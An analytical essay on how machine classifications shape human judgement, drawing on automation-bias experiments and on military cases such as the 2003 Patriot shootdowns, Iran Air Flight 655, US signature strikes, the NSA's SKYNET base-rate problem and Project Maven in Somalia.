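*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tests whether machine judgements have a more lasting effect on people than deference, by measuring the answers people gave before they saw the machine's.

In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers amplified the bias, labelling 65 per cent of new sets "sad".

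Another 50 people first did the task alone and called about 50 per cent of the sets sad. They then did 300 rounds with the classifier. In each round they gave an answer, saw the classifier's label and could change their minds. Their initial answers were "sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first block of rounds and 61 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's label for that set, so they had picked up the bias from earlier rounds.

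When other participants worked with answers that they knew came from people instead of the classifier, their own judgements did not drift. When the experimenters presented human answers as an AI's, or the classifier's answers as a human's, the share of "sad" answers that participants gave rose to about 55 per cent by the last block. Both the classifier's consistent bias and the belief that the answers came from a machine therefore seem to have contributed to the drift.

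The experiment also suggests that training software on uncertain labels can amplify bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. If nothing in a picture predicts its label, a program gets the most answers right by always choosing the more common one. Labels such as "hostile" are often based on incomplete intelligence, so a classifier could amplify a small bias among annotators in the same way. Glickman and Sharot tested only one cycle of the loop, from people to a classifier to other people.

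It is less clear that anyone's concept of sadness changed. The classifier was still running when the researchers measured the drift, so participants may have been anticipating its labels. They may also have become more willing to answer "sad" when in doubt, without seeing the faces any differently.

Another of their experiments did test people after the machine's output had stopped. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. When they repeated the task, they chose white men more often, while people who had looked at abstract patterns instead did not. This is closer to the military concern, because an analyst also has an idea of what a typical fighter looks like.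 But the second test came straight after the pictures, so the shift may have been brief.

### Errors that outlast the machine

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied what people did after a machine stopped helping them. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the other half it was negative. People without help applied the rule almost perfectly.

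Some participants also saw a label from a supposed AI above each picture. The label was correct for 50 of the 60 samples but wrong for the other ten, which had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones and which it treated as mostly dark. After the 60 samples, the labels disappeared and everyone continued alone. In another experiment, some people worked with the AI first and then alone, while others did the reverse.

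Vicente and Matute repeated the procedure in a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), but first told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Here the AI was always wrong about samples with 60 per cent dark cells. Participants' error rates on the samples it mislabelled were as follows.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI labels |
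|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | AI labels in first phase | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI labels | 6% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | AI labels in first phase | 37% | 33% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment | AI labels, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI labels and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No AI labels | 4% | 6% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making the same mistakes as the AI when they later worked without it. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have stopped examining the samples carefully and needed time to start again, or may have learned a new criterion from the labels.

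Their 2023 results suggest that participants had adopted a new criterion rather than become careless. Careless people should make mistakes in both directions, but participants who had worked with the AI made almost none on the mirror-image samples, which had 60 per cent dark cells and which the AI had labelled correctly. They also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's errors, although neither the rule nor the AI had given them an answer for such samples. In the third experiment they classified 3.7 of five such samples in that direction, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet used the AI. Some participants behaved as if the boundary for "mostly dark" had moved from half to somewhere below 40 per cent. An analyst who gradually needs less evidence to call a truck military would make the same kind of error.

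Participants varied widely around these averages, and many copied few or none of the mistakes. Failure to notice that the AI was unreliable does not fully explain the copying, since 81 per cent of participants in the third experiment of 2023 said they had detected errors in its labels. Practising without the AI first did not prevent copying either. The group that did so made errors on 7 per cent of the critical samples while working alone and on 37 per cent once the labels appeared.

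This is the strongest evidence in these studies for concept change, because people sorted new cases differently when they had the correct facts and no machine output. It does not show that the change lasts, since the phase without the AI directly followed the phase with it, and in the later studies the whole task took about 15 minutes. The same two researchers also ran the replications, using the same sort of samples.

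#### Do warnings help?

Warnings helped somewhat in the 2026 experiments. In the first experiment, one group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80 per cent were correct. With the AI on, the first group made errors on 13 per cent of the critical samples and the second on 20 per cent, compared with 29 per cent among people who had read neither statement. The only statistically clear difference was between the first group and those who had read neither, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI phase.

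In the third experiment, a general warning hardly reduced errors while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did reduce them afterwards, because the group without a warning still did clearly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the group with a warning did not. The support for this is weak, because the error rates of the two groups that had used the AI, 15 and 24 per cent, did not differ significantly. Both groups also leaned in the same direction as the AI on the evenly mixed samples.

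The first experiment suggests why general warnings have a limited effect. Participants who had no information about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that 22 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17 per cent, yet they copied its errors more than anyone else. People who know that about one label in six is wrong still don't know which ones are wrong. A warning that the AI confuses samples close to the boundary would have been more useful. A military equivalent would list the kinds of vehicle or signal that a classifier tends to get wrong.

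### From volunteers to trained operators

Trained professionals also defer to machines. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies, and another in which clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately after incorrect AI advice. In their 2026 paper, they describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the criteria behind the predictions and adopted them. One case study cannot show how common this is, but it concerns professionals at work, where the changes that critics of military AI fear would have to occur.

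The percentages from the experiments do not transfer to military systems, because the advice was wrong half of the time in the aircraft task and random in the drone task. The operator of a good military system might see it perform correctly for weeks, which could make deference worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

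A more accurate system may still be the better choice even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. In a hypothetical case, one system is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 vehicles, and its wary operators catch 90 of those errors, leaving 10. Another is wrong about only 10, and its trusting operators catch 5, leaving 5. Defenders of military AI can fairly point to the second system's lower total. But its operators would be less likely to notice if the enemy changed its vehicles and the error rate rose tenfold.

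Targeting staff have protections that the participants lacked, such as colleagues, several sources of intelligence and, in a planned strike, days to use them. They may also face pressures that the experiments left out. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Better training for individual operators would not remove the resulting errors, because they would come from the organisation.

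Unlike targeting, the tasks also had clear answers. An aircraft's tail has a certain shape, and a tissue sample either has more dark cells or it doesn't, but no such rule settles whether someone is a "fighter" or has "hostile intent". Less confident participants were the ones who gave way to Holbrook and colleagues' robot, so people may rely on a machine even more when the category itself is vague. However, an experienced intelligence officer can draw on years of other cases when judging who is a "fighter", while participants in the tissue experiments had learned their rule minutes before. None of these experiments tested serving targeting staff, so the size of either effect among them is unknown.

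### Learning a better concept

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with an algorithm that was always correct, one that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points, and one that was accurate on average but erratic. They again gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

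With the accurate algorithm, the average error in participants' own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates moved about 2 points to the right. When new groups spent longer with a single algorithm, both the improvement and the bias grew over time. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. An army therefore could not find out whether software is changing its analysts' judgement just by asking them.

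Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, deliberately taught people ideas from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. This differs slightly from the criteria by which a person sorts things, but a player who learns such a concept will also sort positions differently, seeing that several of them call for the same plan.

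The method starts from the long list of numbers that AlphaZero computes inside its network for each position. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, a vector *v*, and find it by solving

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to the concept constraints.

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Making it small pushes most entries to zero, which keeps the concept concise. The constraints tie the vector to what the concept is meant to capture, which can be a single position or a sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search selects.

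To discard most of what a player could not use, Schut and colleagues then kept a vector only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI system without the concept could learn it and do better at a task. For each remaining concept, they chose positions that illustrated it well. In one, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

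Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second attempt, and their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. Practice at this kind of puzzle may explain part of the gain, since the study had only four players and compared their results with their own earlier scores. The result is still good evidence that experts can learn a useful idea from a machine and apply it themselves.

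The grandmasters learned under unusually good conditions, because they knew they were studying a machine's ideas and could work through each plan and reject it if it failed. The participants who copied an AI's errors about tissue samples had only labels, with no reasons for them.

The measure of success also depended on chess. Schut and colleagues scored the players by their agreement with AlphaZero, which is sensible because game results show that AlphaZero plays better than any human. Scoring people by their agreement with a targeting program would require a similar check of the program's accuracy. An air force could check a program that recognises aircraft, because it can find out the right answers. To check one that classifies people as "fighters", it would first have to collect cases in which investigators had established who the people were, and armies have far fewer of those.

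## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

Air defence crews have both followed a machine that was wrong and disregarded one that was right, the two errors that the experiments measured. In 2003 the crew of a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet because their system had labelled it an enemy missile. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they took for a fighter diving at them, although their consoles showed it climbing.

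### The Tornado

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software sorts them into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). Operators see each object's category as a symbol on a screen.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado with a crew of two was returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the RAF board of inquiry's findings, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot was beginning to descend when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software had matched the Tornado's flight profile to a stored description of such missiles. The description covered many types from around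 the world and was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query with a code and should have exposed the mistake. The battery queried the track but got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

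The software treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the fault contributed to the wrong label and also removed the main means of correcting it. An operator could easily have taken the label and the missing reply for two independent pieces of evidence, when the label was partly based on the missing reply.

The crew also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its own communications link, not that it fired by itself. With more information about the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with broken IFF.

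The crew had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the battery had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board described this crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal described them as newly trained. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) repeats a report that the officer who made the decision was 22 and fresh from training. All three descriptions may be true, because the training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught crews to spot false alarms.

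The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them. They had also complied with their rules of engagement.

Bode and Watts write that in this war the US used the Patriot in automatic mode, which lets it fire unless an operator vetoes the shot. In the board's account, however, the crew decided to launch. The crew were in the loop, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the machine that had mislabelled it.

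### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. It did identify general weaknesses. The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, air-defence units shared too little information, and the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

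The panel accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a protocol. But in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile would sound very reliable, yet it would produce

41,000 / 20,000 ≈ 2

false missiles alongside the nine real ones. By Bode and Watts's count, the two friendly aircraft did in fact make up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements.

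The automation also protected people. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriots had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. None caused damage or deaths. The board still recommended giving operators more control.

### What the Aegis system recorded

The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers, displays and weapons. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

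The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported to the captain or believed by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending in the last half-minute before the decision |
| IFF | Only code 6760, in the mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
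| Speed | About 380 knots at the end | 445 knots, in the ship's report afterwards |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Off the usual airliner route and moving into an attack position |

Many later summaries get parts of this wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that the Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's belief that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Bode and Watts correctly write that Aegis showed the airliner ascending, but twelve pages later they write that the instruments were "correctly displaying" a descent. Kahn and colleagues overstate the crew's error when they write that it rejected the computer's correct identification, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied an altitude and a code that suggested an airliner,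 although military aircraft can also use the civilian mode.

Another common explanation for the false altitude is a mix-up of track numbers. Aegis first listed the flight as 4474 and then changed this to 4131, and the old number went to a distant US Navy aircraft. Bode and Watts, drawing on later analyses, suggest that this confusion produced the false altitude. The official report records the change but offers different explanations. An operator may have misread range as altitude on the console, or may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. Since the range was falling, either mistake would have sounded like a dive.

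### How the crew came to see an attack

Before the airliner took off, the crew already had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then stressed that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In April 1988, Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle at sea.

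An operator first labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 after seeing a military code on a separate IFF display. The supervisor had selected the airliner but left the query equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by weather that carried signals unusually far.

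Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen that the captain and his senior officers shared. The screen now displayed a human guess alongside the radar data. It did not show altitude, which was available only on individual consoles.

Most of the other readings were correct, and the crew interpreted them to fit the label. The aircraft was flying towards the ship, but its airway led in that direction. It did not answer radio warnings, but an airline pilot busy with take-off was probably not listening to the distress channel. It had left 27 minutes after the scheduled time of the only airliner due that morning, but that airliner could have been delayed. Each of these facts fitted an attack and a civilian flight about equally well, so they should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of which it was, but the crew already expected an attack and saw them as confirmation.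 One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

Altitude was different, because a steady climb is evidence against an attack. About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the officers' information coordinator began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator's own console showed it climbing. So did the console of the captain's chief adviser on air defence, who passed the report on without checking the display and later told investigators about relying on trusted colleagues. The operator who broadcast warnings on the military channel had read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000 and then 9,000 feet, but later remembered the aircraft starting to descend at about that point.

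Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously distorts the data that contradict it. The idea fits the evidence, but the specialists proposed it after the event and could not test it. Crew members may also have misremembered some details later. Several sailors recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which investigators traced to the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

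Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, since the aircraft would have remained a possible attacker anyway. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Rogers's earlier restraint gives Crist's view some support. At 20 miles, Rogers already had the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings, but he held fire because the aircraft was giving off no military radar signals. But the distance had halved by the time he fired, which could also explain his decision.

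The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged that it was not a threat, and two of its crew took it for a regular passenger flight. The crew had an easier task because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it, but their judgement still shows that the aircraft could be identified correctly from the available data.

### Where the wrong category came from

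The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado, and its crew accepted the classification. On the Vincennes, the crew misclassified the airliner themselves and then entered their label on the ship's display. Telling crews to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made matters worse on the Vincennes. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's data system had been his only source of information.

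A rule that a human must approve each attack would not have prevented either shootdown, because a human approved both. More specific measures might have prevented them. A Patriot crew who knew that the classification already took a missing IFF reply into account would have had less reason to count it again as evidence. An altitude figure on the Vincennes's large screen would have let a dozen people notice that the aircraft was climbing.

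Neither case is good evidence of concept change. The Patriot crew knew what a Tornado was but deferred to the system's label, and the Vincennes crew misidentified one aircraft.

Rogers expected airliners to fly exactly along the centre of an airway and was suspicious of any that flew three or four miles to one side, although the airway was 20 miles wide. A screen in front of his air-defence adviser showed the airway as a single line. Such a display could give its users too narrow an idea of a normal civilian flight. But Rogers attributed his expectation to watching airliners in the Gulf, and the investigators did not ask whether the display had contributed.

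### Does practice set the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, examined 28 air-defence systems and several shootdowns. They argue that decades of using such systems have lowered the norm for human control, meaning the shared understanding of what is appropriate, which need not be written down. In their account, engineers automated one task after another through upgrades, and operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Several close-range systems can now go from detecting a target to firing in about six seconds. Armed forces bought such weapons, trained people to use them and came to treat a few seconds of supervision as normal, although no government announced that this was enough. An article in E-International Relations makes a similar argument about remote warfare.

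Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, observed in *Patriot Wars* that little more than a "warm body" at the controls satisfies the requirement (Hawley 2017, quoted in Bode and Watts).

If Bode and Watts are right, practice has already weakened the standard that diplomats are negotiating in Geneva. The 2026 talks give this some support, since Singapore's delegate cited existing air defence practice to argue against Ireland's stricter wording.

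Defenders of the armed forces can reply that they treated these shootdowns as failures and made changes, which suggest they had not simply accepted a minimal human role. After Flight 655, the US defence secretary announced new displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and a seven-year research project led to a redesign of the Aegis controls. After the Tornado was shot down, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Patriot crews also had to get specific permission from the air force before firing.

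Bode and Watts think the changes were too small. Patriot training became slightly longer but not very different, and an army project to improve it did not go as planned. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the known IFF problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. The permission rule could protect friendly pilots but leave troops on the ground exposed. Hawley wrote that it "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

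The evidence is strong that operators' tasks shrank and that armies tolerated known faults. The evidence that standards for human control changed is weaker, because Bode and Watts concentrate on disasters and do not compare what officers considered adequate control before and after automation. Flight 655 also doesn't fit their argument well, because the crew had plenty of discretion and used it badly. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, and gives ship self-defence as a possible example.

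States may also accept brief supervision in air defence as a special case, because the alternative is to let a missile hit. Bode and Watts's argument would be much stronger if armed forces accepted equally brief supervision when they had no need to hurry, for example by giving an analyst a few seconds to approve an attack on a person at home.

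## Signature strikes: treating a pattern of behaviour as proof of a militant

In a "signature strike", the attackers do not know who their targets are, but see behaviour that matches a pattern, the signature, that they associate with militants. The United States has often used drones to attack suspected insurgents this way. Drone crews have to decide what kind of person they are watching, whereas an air-defence crew has to decide what kind of object is approaching, and investigators can usually establish afterwards what the object was.

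### How signature strikes began

The CIA began its drone attacks in Pakistan in 2004, at first targeting known leaders of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In 2008 President George W. Bush let the agency attack groups of suspected fighters without establishing who they were, and Barack Obama continued the practice, as the journalist Daniel Klaidman has recounted. The agency attacked such groups because fighters based in Pakistan's tribal areas were crossing the border to attack American troops in Afghanistan, and few of them were on any list of names.

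Soldiers normally don't know the names of the people they shoot at, and recognise enemies by their uniforms. Guerrillas seldom wear uniforms, and Suchman argues that American counterterrorism used profiling by ethnicity and behaviour instead.

Analysts looked for signatures in a "pattern of life", the routine that drone video and phone records reveal over days or weeks, such as who sleeps in a house, when they leave and whom they call. This surveillance can also protect civilians, for instance by showing that children walk past a compound every morning at eight. A common category, "military-age male", covers any man or older boy who looks old enough to fight. A camera several kilometres up can record a person's sex and apparent age, but these have no bearing on whether the person is a lawful target.

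In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada spent hours watching three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and counting the military-age males. According to a transcript that the Los Angeles Times published the next year, crew members took the passengers' prayers as a sign that they were fighters, and disputed a report from image analysts that children were present. Helicopters then killed 23 unarmed people. Commanders ordered the attack to protect nearby troops, so it was not a CIA signature strike, but the crew reasoned in much the same way. They interpreted the video themselves, without a classifier.

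Analysts relying on a signature can also identify a militant compound correctly but be wrong about who is inside. In January 2015 the CIA attacked a compound near the Afghan border after hundreds of hours of surveillance had convinced it that al-Qaeda was there. The strike killed an al-Qaeda leader the agency had not known was present. It also killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, who had never shown up in the pattern-of-life surveillance, presumably because their captors kept them indoors.

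### The legal test and the data test

International humanitarian law allows attacks on people outside a regular army if they belong to an organised armed group that is fighting in the conflict, or for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits membership to people with a continuous combat function, so a group's cook or fundraiser remains a civilian. An act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and supports one side against the other. The United States defines membership more broadly but still considers a person's role or conduct.

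Analysts who search data for militants instead test whether a person's recorded behaviour resembles that of known militants. The two tests often give the same result. Men launching rockets at a base, for example, meet both, whoever they are. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller reviewed the signatures that journalists had reported by 2013 and concluded that some, such as handling explosives, could justify an attack, but that others, such as being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, could not.

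The tests produced different results for Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was experimenting with SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved and called like al-Qaeda's couriers. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was probably Zaidan's, as The Intercept (2015) reported from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden in person, so it is not surprising that he travelled like a courier. But interviewing al-Qaeda's leaders is neither membership nor direct participation. A journalist and a courier travel for different purposes, and phone records don't contain the purpose of a trip.

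The NSA's presentation labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a number in a terrorist database, so the label probably came from earlier intelligence rather than from SKYNET. The agency declined to explain the basis for the label.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether the person is one. The US Defense Department used to deny in its law of war manual that customary law included this presumption, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes. The department reversed its position in 2023, and the manual now tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

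According to the same article, the law gives no particular reason to treat a program's output differently from an informant's tip, since both can be wrong. This is a fair point in favour of using data, but relying heavily on phone records risks judging people by whom they know rather than by what they did.

### Counting the dead

In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this to the newspaper, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of an al-Qaeda leader, were probably up to no good. A source who leaked military documents to The Intercept in 2015 described a similar rule in Afghanistan, where forces recorded unidentified men as "enemy killed in action" unless evidence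 later cleared them.

The government denied having such a rule. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones since 2009 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The accompanying statement said that men of military age could be non-combatants and the United States did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. Officials could still have assumed that most of the unidentified dead were fighters. Outsiders could not check, because the director published only totals.

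On 1 April 2018, an American strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). A Pentagon investigation acknowledged the two deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). AFRICOM still reports very few civilian deaths. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* counts 14 strikes in early 2025 that AFRICOM assessed had killed about 76 combatants and no civilians.

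A rule that presumes the dead to be militants makes it nearly impossible to find out how accurate a signature is. Suppose that strikes kill 60 fighters and 40 farmers, and that relatives prove two of the farmers innocent. The record then shows 98 militants, 38 of whom were farmers, and the signature looks 98 per cent accurate.

### SKYNET and the base rate

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains NSA slides from June 2012 on detecting couriers. The analysts started with seven phones that they had linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find phones with similar behaviour among about 55 million that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

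The program described each phone by 80 features of its travel and use. One was the number of different mobile-network cells the phone had connected to, since the couriers travelled more than most people. A second presentation, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), lists other behaviour that interested the agency, including regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card, and phones that received calls but made none. All of this has innocent explanations. For example, a lorry driver travels constantly, and someone who has run out of phone credit may only be able to receive calls.

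The analysts' first method averaged the features of the known couriers' phones and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. To identify half of the couriers, it had to flag 20 per cent of ordinary phones. They then tried a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. It identified half of the couriers while flagging 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones.

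To get more training examples, the analysts searched old intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers whose travel looked "interesting". Adding these numbers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008 per cent, while the model still missed half of the couriers.

Both rates sound tiny, but the program had 55 million phones to sort:

55,000,000 × 0.18% = 99,000

55,000,000 × 0.008% = 4,400

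The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) repeats the website Ars Technica's calculation that the higher rate would mislabel nearly 99,000 people. The arithmetic is right, but the figures in the slides are for phone identifiers. One person may use several, so fewer people would be mislabelled.

It would still be far larger than any plausible number of couriers, since al-Qaeda's leaders were in hiding and could hardly have trusted thousands of people with their messages. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers, so the table below uses three possible values and assumes that the program finds half of the couriers' phones.

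| Couriers' phones in Pakistan | Correct flags, at 0.18% false alarms | Correct flags, at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

With 100 such phones, about one flag in 2,000 would be right at the first error rate and one in 90 at the second.

The error rates are uncertain. A miss rate of half means missing three or four of seven phones, so one more or one fewer missed courier would change the rate by 14 percentage points. The table of results, which is clearer in the American Civil Liberties Union's copy, indicates that the analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 phones. If so, the false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent represents about eight phones, and chance alone could have halved or doubled it.

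According to the slides, the NSA's analysts tested SKYNET by holding out each of the seven phones in turn, training the program on the rest, and checking whether it could find the missing one. The criticism that they tested the program on the same records they had used to train it was therefore mistaken. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the agency did not appear to have used new data, and Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights, said that the results would be worthless if the training and test records were the same. Holding out phones prevents a program from succeeding by memorising its examples, but it does not help if the seven couriers had unusually similar habits. Ball also warned, in remarks quoted by Boing Boing (2016), that such a model will overlook terrorists who differ from the known ones.

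The analysts also looked at the 500 phones with the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random 500, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". The result is about 33 times better than chance, but it measures agreement with earlier suspicions, which covered many kinds of people. The Intercept found that the top results included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and one person described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

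No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output alone led to a drone strike, though some coverage implied that its errors led to strikes, as in the title of Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The analysts called their findings preliminary, and in the second presentation the courier model is one input among many, with people reviewing the travel reports. A courier may also be more useful alive, since the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. According to Just Security's article, it is much more likely that such programs supplied one source of intelligence among several.

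Phone data did contribute to strikes, though. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Even when a score was only one source among several, it could mislead an analyst who took it as independent confirmation of a suspicion based on the same phone records. The missing IFF reply could mislead the Patriot crew in much the same way.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

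*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the US military brought Project Maven's software to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The number of strikes the software aided remains classified, so the study compares all the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the summary's figures.

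| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
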